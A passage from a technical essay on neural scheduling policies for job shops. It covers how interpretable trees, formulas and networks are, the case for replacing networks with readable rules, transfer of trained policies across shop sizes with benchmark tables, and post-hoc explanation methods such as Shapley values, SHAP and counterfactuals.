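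An input doesn't necessarily matter just because the network receives it. DANIEL, an attention network for scheduling flexible job shops, receives a vector that summarises the whole shop. When Xiao and colleagues removed this vector, the average makespan improved very slightly, from 589.44 to 589.12.

Finally, the same training procedure can produce different policies. In *SLAB* (2026), a study of scheduling in factories that make building modules, researchers trained a network three times for orders of 20 modules, changing only the random seed. Late in training the makespan averaged 275.3 hours, but the averages of the individual runs differed by up to 18.1 hours, or nearly 7%. With a different lower bound on the makespan, the overall average was 263.0 hours and the runs differed by up to 10.5 hours. An engineer who had worked out how one of these networks behaves would have to repeat the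 analysis after retraining.

Readable policies can also vary between training runs. Lassoued and colleagues criticise genetic programming, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection, because each run can end with a different best formula. They contrast it with reinforcement learning, which gives reproducible results under a fixed seed. The contrast is weak, since a fixed seed can also make a run of genetic programming repeatable, and it doesn't show for either method that another seed would have produced a similar policy. Variation between runs is thus a fault of the training method, but it is more troublesome when the policy is unreadable, because sets of weights can't be compared line by line as formulas can.

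### A huge tree and a long formula

A binary decision tree with 10,000 leaves is interpretable one decision at a time, but not as a whole. It contains 9,999 yes-or-no tests. If the tree is balanced, no decision needs more than 14 of them, so a planner can trace any single choice in a few minutes. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds per test would take about 28 hours, and few people would remember the first branches by the end.

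Which of these a factory needs depends on the situation. After an incident, investigators want the path that led to one action. Before approval, an assessor may want to know whether any path starts another batch while the warm tank is full. The tree may be easier to verify than to read, because a computer can search 10,000 leaves for such a path.

A priority formula with 80 terms is harder to classify. Ranking 20 waiting jobs means evaluating 1,600 terms, which is easy with a spreadsheet. If the formula is a weighted sum, the difference between two jobs' priorities is also a sum of 80 parts. The reader can sort these by size and may find that five of them decide which job ranks higher. This does not work if the formula combines its terms in products, ratios and maxima, because the effect of one quantity then depends on the values of others. Such a formula may be little easier to read than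 a small network, which is also a long formula that someone could calculate by hand.

A policy written in symbols is therefore not necessarily interpretable. A practical test is whether a reader can predict, in the time available, which job the policy will pick and how that choice would change if one processing time doubled. The additive formula might pass it, but the nested one probably would not.

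### A network that selects named rules

The rule-selecting system of Lassoued and colleagues is a more common hard case. They call its action selections "inherently explainable by the selected dispatching rule". In their example state, the network gives the most-work-remaining rule a probability of 80%, which they interpret as a preference, under the current conditions, for jobs with much work left. This interpretation restates the output without identifying the conditions that produced the 80% or what would have lowered it to 20%.

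Lassoued and colleagues wrote that the policy network in their previous scheduler "remained a black box". Their new system still contains a policy network trained with PPO, which now picks the rule the program follows. The system also displays the shop as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as jobs progress. A planner can use the diagram to check that the program followed the selected rule, but not to find out why the network selected it.

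The planner may learn little even from the name of the rule. Lassoued and colleagues observed that different rules often pick the same job. In their results, first in first out, shortest processing sequence and longest waiting time have identical makespans on all eight Taillard instances, so these three probably make the same choices almost everywhere. If the network selects one of them, the planner learns nothing from its choice over the other two. The network also commits to each rule for five steps, so by the fifth operation the state has changed four times since the rule was selected.

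Zeng, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid intelligence for dynamic job-shop scheduling with deep reinforcement learning*, built a similar selector and described it more accurately. They called the rules formalised human knowledge and the agent that selects them "black-box intelligence". A person can trace only the last step in the policy's mapping from state to action, so the whole policy is a black box by the definition above.

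The menu still provides a useful guarantee. If no rule on it starts a batch when the tank is full, the policy never will either, whatever the network selects. This guarantee covers only properties that can be checked one decision at a time. A policy that keeps switching between rules can leave a job waiting indefinitely, even if each rule would eventually finish every job when used alone.

Replacing the selector with a program would remove the unreadable part. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example in which the policy selects the most-work-remaining rule if a weighted sum of five measured quantities exceeds zero. The number of available operations has a weight of +1.20, and the variability of operation times has a weight of −1.84. A planner can see that more variable operation times lower the sum, and can calculate how much variability would prevent the policy from selecting the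 rule.

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, ran into the same difficulty with vehicle routing. They copied neural policies into a set of short, readable programs, with a neural component that sets each program's weight in each state. Anyone can inspect the programs and their weights, but not the reason the network assigns those weights.

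### Studies of what happens inside the networks

Researchers can also try to interpret the network itself, but hardly anyone seems to have done this for job-shop networks, at least among preprints. Zeng and colleagues came closest by plotting their network's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on each operation when it encodes another. They took the plots as confirmation that the network learns complex relationships between operations. But attention weights don't show what the network does with the information, so the plots don't explain its choice of rule.

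There is more work on routing, where a network chooses the order in which to visit a set of points. *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used probes, which are simple models that test whether a known quantity can be predicted from a network's internal vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express each vector as a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that individual features will have a recognisable meaning. Both papers appeared in October 2025, and each was presented as a first.

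A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, made this criticism of the earlier studies and tried to address it by changing the vectors. They took the second-ranked move of a network called LEHD and let the network complete the route from there. They then returned to the original decision and nudged the vectors of the points two to five steps ahead on this alternative route, leaving those of the two competing moves unchanged. Using random nudges as a control, they report evidence that this shifted LEHD's preference towards the second-ranked move, which suggests that LEHD's next move depends partly on its predictions of later moves.

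Two older networks, POMO and AM, follow patterns simple enough to describe in a sentence. POMO moves clockwise around the starting point, going back and forth between the outer and inner points, and AM does much the same anticlockwise. When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered points, it went back and forth within one cluster before moving to the next.

These descriptions summarize a strategy and would not predict every move. Similar descriptions may also be hard to produce for scheduling. A clockwise sweep is visible when someone draws the route on a map, but a job shop has no such map, so researchers would first have to guess which quantities to look for.

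### The argument for replacing networks with rules

Scheduling papers usually make the case for readable policies in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Safety-critical production needs a justified assurance that the policy will not cause harm.
2. Such assurance requires an understanding of how the policy decides.
3. Nobody can understand a deep network in this way.
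4. People can understand a symbolic rule in this way.

Therefore, rules should replace networks.

Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026) write in *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* that black-box neural policies "lack the interpretability required for safety-critical manufacturing". Their paper, from May 2026, introduces RACE-Sched, in which a language model rewrites dispatching rules while the shop is running. For the claim about interpretability, they cite a 2026 article by Kai Li and four co-authors in *Expert Systems with Applications*. Judging by its title, that article uses deep reinforcement learning to schedule dynamic flexible job shops, so it presents the kind of scheduler they criticise.

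Such an article can show how well a network schedules, and it may mention opacity in passing. But that remark depends on what assessors of dangerous plants need and on whether people can read one kind of policy better than another, and judging by the title, Li and colleagues did not study either question.

Cao and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, Learning to Dispatch, for the claims that neural decisions are hard to interpret and may be sensitive to the details of training. In its closing section on broader impact, the paper says that its design sacrifices interpretability because of the "unexplainable nature of deep neural networks", which might make it untrustworthy for some applications, but it doesn't test this. The main text doesn't compare training runs either. The claim about interpretability is plausible, but the citation only points to an earlier assertion of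 it.

### Objections to the premises

It is unclear whether most schedulers are safety-critical, since many, like the one in the metal shop, endanger nobody. The need for justified assurance where production is safety-critical is much more widely accepted. A hazard analysis of the particular plant would settle whether its scheduler qualifies, by establishing whether any schedule the policy can produce could lead to harm and how often the policy would trigger a safeguard such as the temperature trip.

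The premise that assurance requires understanding is easier to dispute, because proofs, tests and independent safeguards can all provide some assurance even when nobody understands the policy. For example, RACE-Sched itself adopts a new rule if the rule beats the old one in simulation by set margins, without requiring a person to read it first.

If a policy completes 3,000 independent simulated shifts without a dangerous event, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of such events is below about one in 1,000 shifts, and only for shifts like the simulated ones. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a critical review, likewise points out that results on the tested tasks don't establish performance in other settings. Someone who understands a policy might foresee a failure that no test included. To measure how often this happens, researchers could plant known faults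 in a set of policies, give some reviewers only the test results and proofs, give others the readable policy as well, and count the faults each group finds.

The claim that nobody can understand a deep network was easier to defend in 2020 than it is now. The routing studies are one reason, and another is *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which reports that many features inside a robot's policy keep one meaning in new episodes and can be named. For instance, some become active when the gripper is about to close on a particular bowl. The claim still describes current practice in scheduling, since nobody has published a comparable account of a job-shop network. To disprove it there, researchers would have to describe how such a network chooses, then use that description to predict its choices in new shops and the effects of changing its internal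 vectors.

The last premise, that people can understand a symbolic rule, is hard to defend for the huge tree and the nested formula. More fundamentally, a planner can know exactly how even the shortest rule decides without knowing what will happen when a shop follows it for a week, and safety depends on the outcome. The shortest-processing-time-first rule takes one line, but nobody can tell from that line how long the schedule will be. On the Taillard instances, even its ranking against the most-work-remaining rule changed from one shop to the next.

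There is little evidence on how well people understand these rules in practice. *Scheduling That Speaks* argues that its programs are more interpretable than networks but leaves studies with human subjects to future work. A suitable study would give planners a formula, a tree or a network with attributions and ask them to predict the next job and whether any batch will exceed its permitted wait.

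The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true. They make understanding necessary for assurance but not sufficient, because a planner may fully understand a rule and see that it is dangerous. The argument also assumes a rule that schedules well enough to be worth using.

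## Why a policy trained at one problem size may do worse at another

Critics of neural schedulers also object that the networks do badly on shops larger or smaller than those in training. This would matter in a factory, where the number of open orders changes daily. Training a new policy for every size is often impractical. Kwan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReLA* that it was too resource-intensive for their larger flexible job shops, so they trained on 10 jobs and 5 machines and ran the result on up to 200 jobs. Hoss, Link and Klarmann (2026) found in *Scalable Production Scheduling* that training on 20 × 20 job shops or larger did not converge reliably when the only reward came at the end of the schedule.

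### What counts as scale transfer

Scale transfer means using a policy, without retraining, on problems with more or fewer jobs or machines than it was trained on. Everything else stays the same, including the range of processing times, how jobs move between machines and the kinds of disturbance. A policy that passes a test of scale transfer could still fail when processing times become more variable, machines start to break down, or operations can run on more than one machine.

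Published tests often change several of these things together. *Variational Approach for Job Shop Scheduling* (Oh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested one policy on 50 × 20 instances from two benchmarks, Taillard's and DMU. The DMU set has a wider range of processing times, and in many of its shops every job must finish with one group of machines before it visits the other. The policy's gap was 13.2% on Taillard's instances and 26.7% on DMU's. Most of the increase seems to come from harder shops rather than a failure to transfer, because the gap of the most-work-remaining rule, which involves no training, also rose, from 18.4% to 35.3%.

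*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* separates transfer from two weaker claims: that a program runs at a new size, which the review calls computational reach, and that an architecture works again after separate training. For example, Xiao and colleagues use the same architecture for job shops, flexible job shops and flexible flow shops, but train a separate model for each, so their work does not show transfer between kinds of shop. Their job-shop model is a case of transfer between sizes, because they trained it only at 10 × 10 and tested it on larger benchmark instances.

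### Inputs and outputs of fixed length

A plain multilayer perceptron takes a list of numbers whose length the designer fixes before training. With two numbers per operation, the two-job shop from the first section needs 8 inputs. Adding a third job with two operations raises the total to 12, and the policy can't run at this size because the network has no weights for the last four inputs. If it has one output per job, it also has no output for choosing job C.

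Engineers can leave room for more jobs by giving the network, for example, 20 job slots and filling the empty ones with zeros. The network still cannot handle more than 20 jobs. It also fails on 11 to 20 jobs if the training shops never had more than 10. The training update for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so weights attached to inputs that are always zero during training keep their random starting values.

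*Learning to Dispatch* scores each candidate separately, which removes the limit on the number of jobs, because 100 jobs produce 100 scores. The number of machines can cause a similar problem when each job has a different processing time on each machine, because every added machine makes every job's description longer. The network in *Deep Learning for Unrelated-Machines Scheduling* reads the machines one at a time and updates a fixed-length memory, so each job's vector has the same length however many machines there are.

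These designs let a policy run on problems of different sizes, but they don't ensure that the values inside the network stay within the range seen in training.

### Numbers outside the training range

Hoss and colleagues sum the vectors of all operations and machines to describe the whole shop to their network. They prefer a sum to an average because a sum reflects how much work there is. A 20 × 20 shop has 420 vectors and a 100 × 20 shop has 2,020, so if the average vector stays about the same, the larger shop's sum is almost five times as large.

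The scoring network then receives inputs far larger than any in training. Its hidden units apply tanh, which flattens out near 1 for large inputs. Suppose one unit receives 1.0 from the vector of the whole shop, plus 0 from job A or 0.2 from job B. Its output is 0.76 for A and 0.83 for B, which helps distinguish the two jobs. If the shop's contribution grows to 4.8, the outputs become 0.99986 and 0.99991, which are almost identical.

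An average would not grow in this way, but it would be the same for 10 identical jobs as for 100. Many designers instead divide the inputs by a quantity that grows with the size of the shop. The unrelated-machines network, for instance, divides all times by the largest one in the current state, so doubling all the times does not change its choices.

Inputs expressed as ratios can also fall outside the range seen in training. One input to Oh and colleagues' network is an operation's share of all the work on its machine. This share averages between 11% and 20% in training, where there are 5 to 9 jobs, but only 1% when there are 100 jobs.

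Queues also get longer. A shop with 20 jobs and 20 machines (20 × 20) starts with an average of one job per machine, while a 100 × 20 shop starts with five. Graph networks do not remove this effect. In the graph that Hoss and colleagues use, an operation has at most three links whatever the size of the shop, but a machine is linked to every operation that needs it. For each machine, the network therefore adds up 20 operation vectors in training and 100 in the larger shop.

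### More decisions, and more candidates for each

Scheduling a 100 × 20 shop takes 2,000 decisions, five times as many as a 20 × 20 shop. A bad early choice delays later operations and can lead to a state that was rare in training, where the policy is more likely to choose badly again.

If a policy loses the same amount of time per decision in a small shop and a large one, its total loss is greater in the large shop, but so is the makespan against which that loss is measured. More mistakes therefore do not by themselves mean a larger gap. The gap can grow much faster if one mistake makes the next more likely.

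There is little direct evidence of this compounding in job shops. The tests by Kwan and colleagues come closest, because they ran each policy both by taking the top-scored action and by sampling actions from its probabilities. At 10 × 5, sampling improved their policy's average makespan from 106.6 to 101.1, but at 200 × 5 it worsened the makespan from 1,898 to 1,935. For DANIEL, the older attention network, sampling at 200 × 5 raised the makespan from 1,901 to 2,018, and from 5,924 to 7,093 on shops with more variable processing times.

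Random departures from the top choice could do more harm in a long schedule because their effects compound. They could also be more frequent, since a larger shop offers more candidates. If the best candidate scores 5 points above all the others, which are equal, the softmax gives it a probability of 94% with 10 candidates but only 43% with 200.

Always taking the top-scored action avoids this dilution at the final step, but not inside attention networks, which also use a softmax to set how much each operation contributes to another's vector. As the number of operations grows, the one that matters can receive less weight.

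### Why gaps at different sizes cannot be compared

A policy's gap depends partly on how many jobs there are per machine, so scale transfer can't be tested just by checking whether the gap grows with the size of the shop.

In Taillard's instances, processing times average 50 units. With 15 jobs on 15 machines, each machine has about 750 units of work, but the best known schedules take about 1,230. The machines are idle almost 40% of that time, waiting for jobs to arrive from other machines, so the order of the jobs matters a great deal. With 100 jobs on 20 machines, each machine has about 5,000 units of work, and the best known schedules take about 5,370. A job is nearly always waiting, so most reasonable rules keep the busiest machines working, and every method gets closer to the best known schedule.

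*Scheduling That Speaks* reports gaps for Taillard's instances that show the pattern, though some of the gaps come from earlier papers. The "best of five rules" column uses whichever of five simple rules did best on each instance. The random method picks one of the five rules at random for each decision. The solver, OR-Tools, had a one-hour time limit.

| Size | Jobs per machine | Learning to Dispatch | Best of five rules | Random choice of rule | Solver, one hour |
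|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 1.0 | 26.0% | 17.7% | 27.9% | 0.02% |
| 20 × 20 | 1.0 | 31.6% | 20.4% | 30.0% | 0.7% |
| 20 × 15 | 1.3 | 30.0% | 21.5% | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| 30 × 20 | 1.5 | 33.6% | 23.4% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| 30 × 15 | 2.0 | 33.0% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 2.1% |
| 50 × 20 | 2.5 | 26.5% | 16.6% | 23.9% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 15 | 3.3 | 22.4% | 15.5% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 5.0 | 13.6% | 7.7% | 12.6% | 3.9% |

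Zhang and colleagues trained a separate Learning to Dispatch policy for each problem size up to 30 × 20, so the increase in its gap from 15 × 15 to 30 × 20 does not involve transfer. Only the last three sizes in their tests, 50 × 15, 50 × 20 and 100 × 20, involve transfer.

The 13.6% gap at 100 × 20 comes from the policy trained at 30 × 20 and is 60% smaller than the gap at the training size. This drop does not by itself show excellent transfer, because the gap of the best simple rule fell by two-thirds over the same step. In absolute terms, Learning to Dispatch's excess over the best known makespan grew from about 320 units at 15 × 15 to about 730 at 100 × 20.

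Choosing the best of five rules for each instance favours the rules somewhat, although a factory could also run all five and keep the best schedule, since each rule takes seconds at most. But the most-work-remaining rule alone had a smaller gap than Learning to Dispatch at every size. Choosing rules at random did about as well as the network.

Gaps measured against a solver with a time limit are even harder to compare across problem sizes, because the solver's own schedules can get worse as the shop grows. Kwan and colleagues' policy was 10.7% behind OR-Tools at 10 × 5 but 3.1% ahead at 100 × 10, where the solver had not found a very good schedule after half an hour.

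A better test would use the same method to train a second policy at the new size and compare the two policies on the same shops. The difference would measure how much performance is lost in transfer. Few studies include this comparison, presumably because it requires the training that scale transfer is supposed to avoid.

Zhang and colleagues tested two policies on larger shops. On Taillard's 100 × 20 instances, the policy trained at 20 × 20 had a gap of 16.6%, compared with 13.6% for the one trained at 30 × 20. On randomly generated shops of the same size, the gaps were 10.9% and 9.4%, respectively. Training on larger shops helped, but these results don't show how well a policy trained at 100 × 20 would have done.

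### How Learning to Dispatch beat the simple rules in 2020

Zhang and colleagues reported, correctly, that their policies clearly outperformed four simple rules at every size, but the versions of the rules they compared against were weak. This table compares the gaps they reported for three common rules with those in *Scheduling That Speaks*.

| Method | 15 × 15, Zhang and colleagues | 15 × 15, *Scheduling That Speaks* | 100 × 20, Zhang and colleagues | 100 × 20, *Scheduling That Speaks* |
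|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest processing time first | 54.8% | 25.9% | 41.0% | 14.4% |
| Most work remaining first | 56.7% | 19.2% | 32.9% | 8.3% |
| Most operations remaining first | 45.0% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Learning to Dispatch | 26.0% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

The network easily beats the rules in the first and third columns. In the other two, it loses to the most-work-remaining and most-operations-remaining rules, and at 15 × 15 it only matches the shortest-processing-time rule. The stronger results for the most-work-remaining rule are probably not due to chance, because Oh and colleagues report similar gaps for it, 21.2% at 15 × 15 and 8.8% at 100 × 20.

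The most likely reason, given in the first section, is that Zhang and colleagues also let the rules pick operations whose machines are busy. If their network chose from the same operations, the comparison was fair and shows that training produced a policy much better than those rules within that scheme. But on these figures the network doesn't beat the best version of the rule a factory could use, which is the comparison a factory would care about.

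### Transfer tests from 2025 and 2026

Hoss and colleagues trained policies on shops of many shapes and compared one trained only at 20 × 20 with the best size-specific policy for each size, a comparison most studies omit. The table gives average makespans on 100 generated shops per size.

| Size | Best policy for that size | Policy trained at 20 × 20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 533.5 | 585.1 | 9.7% |
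| 10 × 10 | 949.2 | 1,008.0 | 6.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 1,464.0 | 1,516.5 | 3.6% |
| 20 × 20 | 1,987.8 | 2,079.7 | 4.6% |
| 30 × 20 | 2,512.4 | 2,652.2 | 5.6% |

The single policy is 4.6% behind even at 20 × 20, where there is no transfer. The policy it is compared with at each size is apparently the best of several, which would give that policy an advantage unrelated to scale. If that advantage is about the same at every size, transfer accounts for around five percentage points of the gap at 6 × 6 and one or two at most elsewhere. On Taillard's 100 × 20 instances, the single policy was only 2.5% behind.

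The policy from Hoss and colleagues was still not a good scheduler. Its average makespan at 100 × 20 was 6,423, about 20% above the best known, while *Scheduling That Speaks* reports a gap of 8.3% for the most-work-remaining rule. Hoss and colleagues report that their policy beats this rule, but their version of the rule averages 8,040, a gap of about 50%. A policy can therefore transfer well between sizes and still do worse than a simple rule at all of them.

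Hoss and colleagues tried smaller and larger training shapes, but 20 × 20 gave the lowest average gap across the test shops. They think the ratio of jobs to machines matters more than size. Conflicts over machines are hardest to resolve when the two numbers are about equal, so a policy trained on such shops would learn to handle a long queue as a series of these conflicts. This explanation fits their results, but they did not examine the network to check it. A follow-up from the same group, *Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), keeps the numbers of jobs and machines equal throughout, so it cannot test the role of the ratio.

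The policy of Oh and colleagues is better evidence that a network can schedule well far outside its training sizes. They trained it on shops with 5 to 9 machines and at most 9 jobs, so no training shop had more than 81 operations. They then tested it on all of Taillard's instances, the largest of which have 2,000. Its gap was 15.7% at 15 × 15, 20.7% at 30 × 20 and 6.6% at 100 × 20, compared with 21.2%, 25.7% and 8.8% for the most-work-remaining rule. The policy's gap was about a quarter smaller than the rule's at 15 × 15 and 100 × 20, and a fifth smaller at 30 × 20, so it largely kept its relative advantage on larger shops. Without a policy trained at 100 × 20 for comparison, nobody can tell how much better training at that size might have made it.

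Oh and colleagues attribute this partly to a first training stage, in which the network learns to reconstruct the shop from a compressed description before it learns to schedule. On the smallest shops, their policy did no better than a version that skipped this stage, but on the largest its makespans were 2% to 3% shorter. The two versions also differed in training time and other training settings, so the first stage may not explain the whole difference.

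The number of machines may be harder to change than the number of jobs. Hitzges and Sagnol trained the unrelated-machines network on optimal decisions, not by reinforcement, using problems with 8 jobs and 4 machines. At that size, a dispatching rule scored 31% higher than the network on a measure that counts both the makespan and penalties for lateness, where lower is better.

With 30 jobs, the network's advantage over the rule was 32% on 8 machines, 18% on 10 and 4% on 12. It also shrank as jobs were added, to 8% with 100 jobs on 4 machines, but this may partly be because all methods tend to give similar results when jobs greatly outnumber machines. That does not explain the fall from 8 machines to 12, where there are fewer jobs per machine. The network may have become worse, or the rule better. Comparing both with the optimal costs would show which, but those are hard to calculate at these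 sizes.

Researchers now commonly test flexible job shop policies on much larger problems than the ones they were trained on. *Dual Representation Enhanced Diffusion Policy for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes a policy trained on small shops that reached an average makespan of 1,833.9 at 200 × 5 without retraining, compared with 1,901.1 for DANIEL. Newer designs can therefore improve results at large sizes, but this comparison does not isolate how much performance is lost in transfer.

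*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, whose literature searches ran to 26 August 2026, concludes that trained policies can transfer within limits. They have worked on larger instances of the same kind of scheduling problem, within the sizes tested, and some have coped with different distributions of processing times. The review found no evidence of general transfer across tasks. The nearest case was GOAL, a model trained on several problems, including the job shop, but it needed further training to adapt to the open shop, where a job's operations can run in any order.

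The conclusion fits the results above, although "bounded" can describe very different outcomes. Oh and colleagues' policy kept most of its advantage in shops with about 25 times as many operations, while the unrelated-machines network lost most of its advantage when the number of machines tripled.

### Whether opacity causes poor transfer

The mechanisms above give little support for the idea that neural policies sometimes transfer poorly because they are hard to read. Fixed-length inputs result from how a policy is laid out, and a readable weighted sum of eight named inputs has no place for a ninth either.

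*Factorized Scheduling Principle* (2026) reports that an additive scoring policy needed training only once, at size 10, while each neural policy it was compared with worked at only one size. The additive policy, which is readable, transfers better in this comparison. But Learning to Dispatch is a neural network that also runs at any size, so being a neural network does not in itself tie a policy to one size.

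Readable formulas can also receive inputs outside their training range. Suppose a formula ranks jobs by processing time plus twice the queue length at the next machine, lowest total first. If processing times run up to 10 hours and queues up to 4 jobs, both terms affect the ranking. In a larger shop with queues of up to 20 jobs, the second term can reach 40, and processing time has little effect on the ranking.

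*Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules* (2026) reported similar transfer problems in formulas evolved for dynamic flexible job shops. Formulas evolved with many jobs also worked well with fewer, but those evolved with few jobs did worse with many. Formulas did significantly worse with either more or fewer machines than they were evolved with. Poor transfer is therefore not limited to neural networks, and Oh and colleagues showed that a neural network can transfer well.

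The two problems may still share a cause. A large number of parameters makes a policy harder to read and could also let it fit peculiarities of its training size. The unrelated-machines network has about 117,000 adjustable parameters, while a short formula may have fewer than ten. Researchers could test this explanation by training networks and formulas of various lengths on the same shops with the same inputs, then measuring how well people can predict each policy's choices and how well each policy transfers. None of the studies above did this.

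Opacity makes poor transfer harder to foresee. Engineers can tell from reading the queue formula that it will neglect processing times in a larger shop. To find such limits in a network, they have to test it across the whole range of jobs and machines they expect in the factory.

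## Explaining a neural scheduler's decisions after the fact

A factory can keep a black-box policy and use a separate program to explain its decisions. Most of these programs calculate feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input contributed to one output, such as the probability of picking a job. Others search for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the state that would have made the policy act differently. Inspectors are more likely to see attributions because the draft annex for medicines calls for them.

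### Shapley values

The most common attributions are based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Here the formula divides a change in probability among the features.

In the two-job shop, job A's next operation takes 3 hours, and the job has 9 hours of work left. Suppose a policy uses only these two features and chooses A with probability 0.9. The table shows the average probability of choosing A when less is known about it.

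| Known about job A | Average probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 |
| Processing time only | 0.5 |
| Remaining work only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Processing time and remaining work together raise the probability by 0.7, but how much each contributes depends on which becomes known first. If processing time comes first, it adds 0.3 and remaining work then adds 0.4. If remaining work comes first, it adds 0.2 and processing time then adds 0.5. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, so processing time gets 0.4 and remaining work gets 0.3, which add up to 0.7.

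For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out *i*, and v(C) is the average output when only the features in C are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in C come before *i*. With two features, this share is always one half.

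Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features, and they are the only division that meets four fairness conditions. The shares add up to the total, features that always contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and a feature's share of the sum of two outputs is the sum of its shares of each.

The policy always receives both features, so "unknown" needs a definition. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, average the policy's action probabilities over the states that share the known values, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. The 0.5 in the table is the average probability of choosing A across all visited states where A's next operation takes 3 hours.

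### SHAP and other approximations

The Shapley formula uses every subset of the features, and the number of subsets grows from four for two features to about 69 billion for 36. Learning to Dispatch has 800 inputs in a 20 × 20 shop, so nobody can calculate its Shapley values exactly from the formula. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for approximating them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers apply SHAP to a policy. They treat the state as the input and the action as the output, and calculate new values for each state in a run.

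The general version, Kernel SHAP, evaluates the policy on a sample of feature subsets. It fills in the features missing from each subset with values from a background data set, usually a sample of past states. It then fits a sum with one term per feature to the results, giving most weight to very small and nearly complete subsets and requiring the terms to add up to the total change in the policy's output.

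The attribution method normally fills in each feature independently, which can create impossible jobs. For example, it might combine job A's 3-hour next operation with another job's 1 hour of remaining work, although remaining work includes the next operation. The policy's response to this impossible job then affects the attribution.

DeepSHAP is a faster version of SHAP for neural networks. It runs the actual state and some background states through the network, then passes the differences back layer by layer to the inputs. Beechey and Şimşek instead train a second network to predict the Shapley values for any state. They prove that an ideally trained and sufficiently flexible network would return the exact values. In practice, the network only approximates them, so its explanations contain errors, and it is also a black box.

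### Input times gradient

A simpler method multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the action's score. Suppose job A's score is 2 − 0.2 × processing time + 0.1 × remaining work. If its processing time is 3 hours and its remaining work is 9 hours, the method attributes −0.6 to processing time and +0.9 to remaining work. It needs no background data and is very quick to calculate.

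However, an input of zero always gets an attribution of zero. If a policy rejects a product because there is no demand for it, the method attributes none of the decision to demand. Attributions can also depend on the choice of units. A tank temperature of 20 °C gets an attribution almost 15 times as large in an equivalent network that takes the temperature in kelvin, because the input is 293 but the rate of change is the same. The method also attributes almost nothing to an input that has pushed the network into a flat region, like the tanh units in the previous section, however large that input's effect was.

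### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual for job A, a program changes the inputs and runs the policy again. Suppose reducing A's remaining work from 9 hours to 5 lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.9 to 0.45. Job B then has a probability of 0.55, so the policy chooses B. The explanation is that the policy would have chosen B if only 5 hours of work had remained on A.

This answer is not in the table of averages because the 0.5 for "processing time only" is an average over many amounts of remaining work, while the counterfactual uses one specific amount. Anyone who has the network can check a counterfactual, but not a Shapley value, by running the network once.

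A decision usually has many counterfactuals, and a careless search may return an impossible one, such as 2 hours of remaining work for a job whose next operation takes 3. Each counterfactual also covers only one change. If it shows that the policy switches from job A to job B at one value of A's remaining work, it doesn't show whether the policy also switches when A has 12 hours left. *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines counterfactuals with Shapley values.

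### A scheduler for household appliances

Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of these methods on a realistic scheduler in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*. They studied a production line at a large German manufacturer of household appliances. One station makes eight types of semi-finished product and puts them into a limited buffer that supplies four final assembly stations. A neural policy decides which type to make next, in lots of 50. Its reward penalises changeovers between types and shortages, which are measured mainly by the ratio of a product's demand in the next 24 hours to how long its stock will last.

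Fischer and colleagues analysed 103 decisions on synthetic data, using DeepSHAP and the input-times-gradient method in the Captum software library. For product 5, which the policy made most often, input times gradient gave the largest values to its own stock (−0.17), product 8's stock (+0.12) and whether the previous lot was also product 5 (+0.10). Ample stock of product 5 thus counted against making more, and having just made it counted in favour because continuing avoids a changeover.

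The two methods did not always agree. For product 8, DeepSHAP largely gave the expected pattern, but the values from input times gradient were too small to interpret with confidence. This may be partly because input times gradient always gives a value of zero when the input is zero. The policy made product 8 only 13 times, so the input that marks it as the previous product was usually zero.

Fischer and colleagues criticised the broader literature on such methods for explanations that are seldom falsifiable, inconsistent terms, and too little attention to planners' knowledge and real conditions. They also objected that the methods usually relate inputs to outputs without establishing causes.

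To address this, the team writes down hypotheses before calculating any attributions, drawing on the reward, its knowledge of the factory and simple statistics about the policy's decisions. One hypothesis might be that low stock of a product makes the policy more likely to produce it. If the attributions agree with a hypothesis, planners receive it as a plain-language explanation. Otherwise, the team checks whether it overlooked something in the factory, then whether the attribution method suits the case, and finally whether the policy itself is faulty.

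Testing hypotheses is better than interpreting plots freely, but the hypotheses in the study were hard to refute. Under the shortage hypothesis, ample stock of a product should count against making more of it, but under the changeover hypothesis, the policy may continue with the same product anyway, so either result could fit. The team had also examined the policy's decisions on the same data before writing the hypotheses. A stricter test would be to predict the stock level at which the policy switches products and then check the prediction in the simulator.

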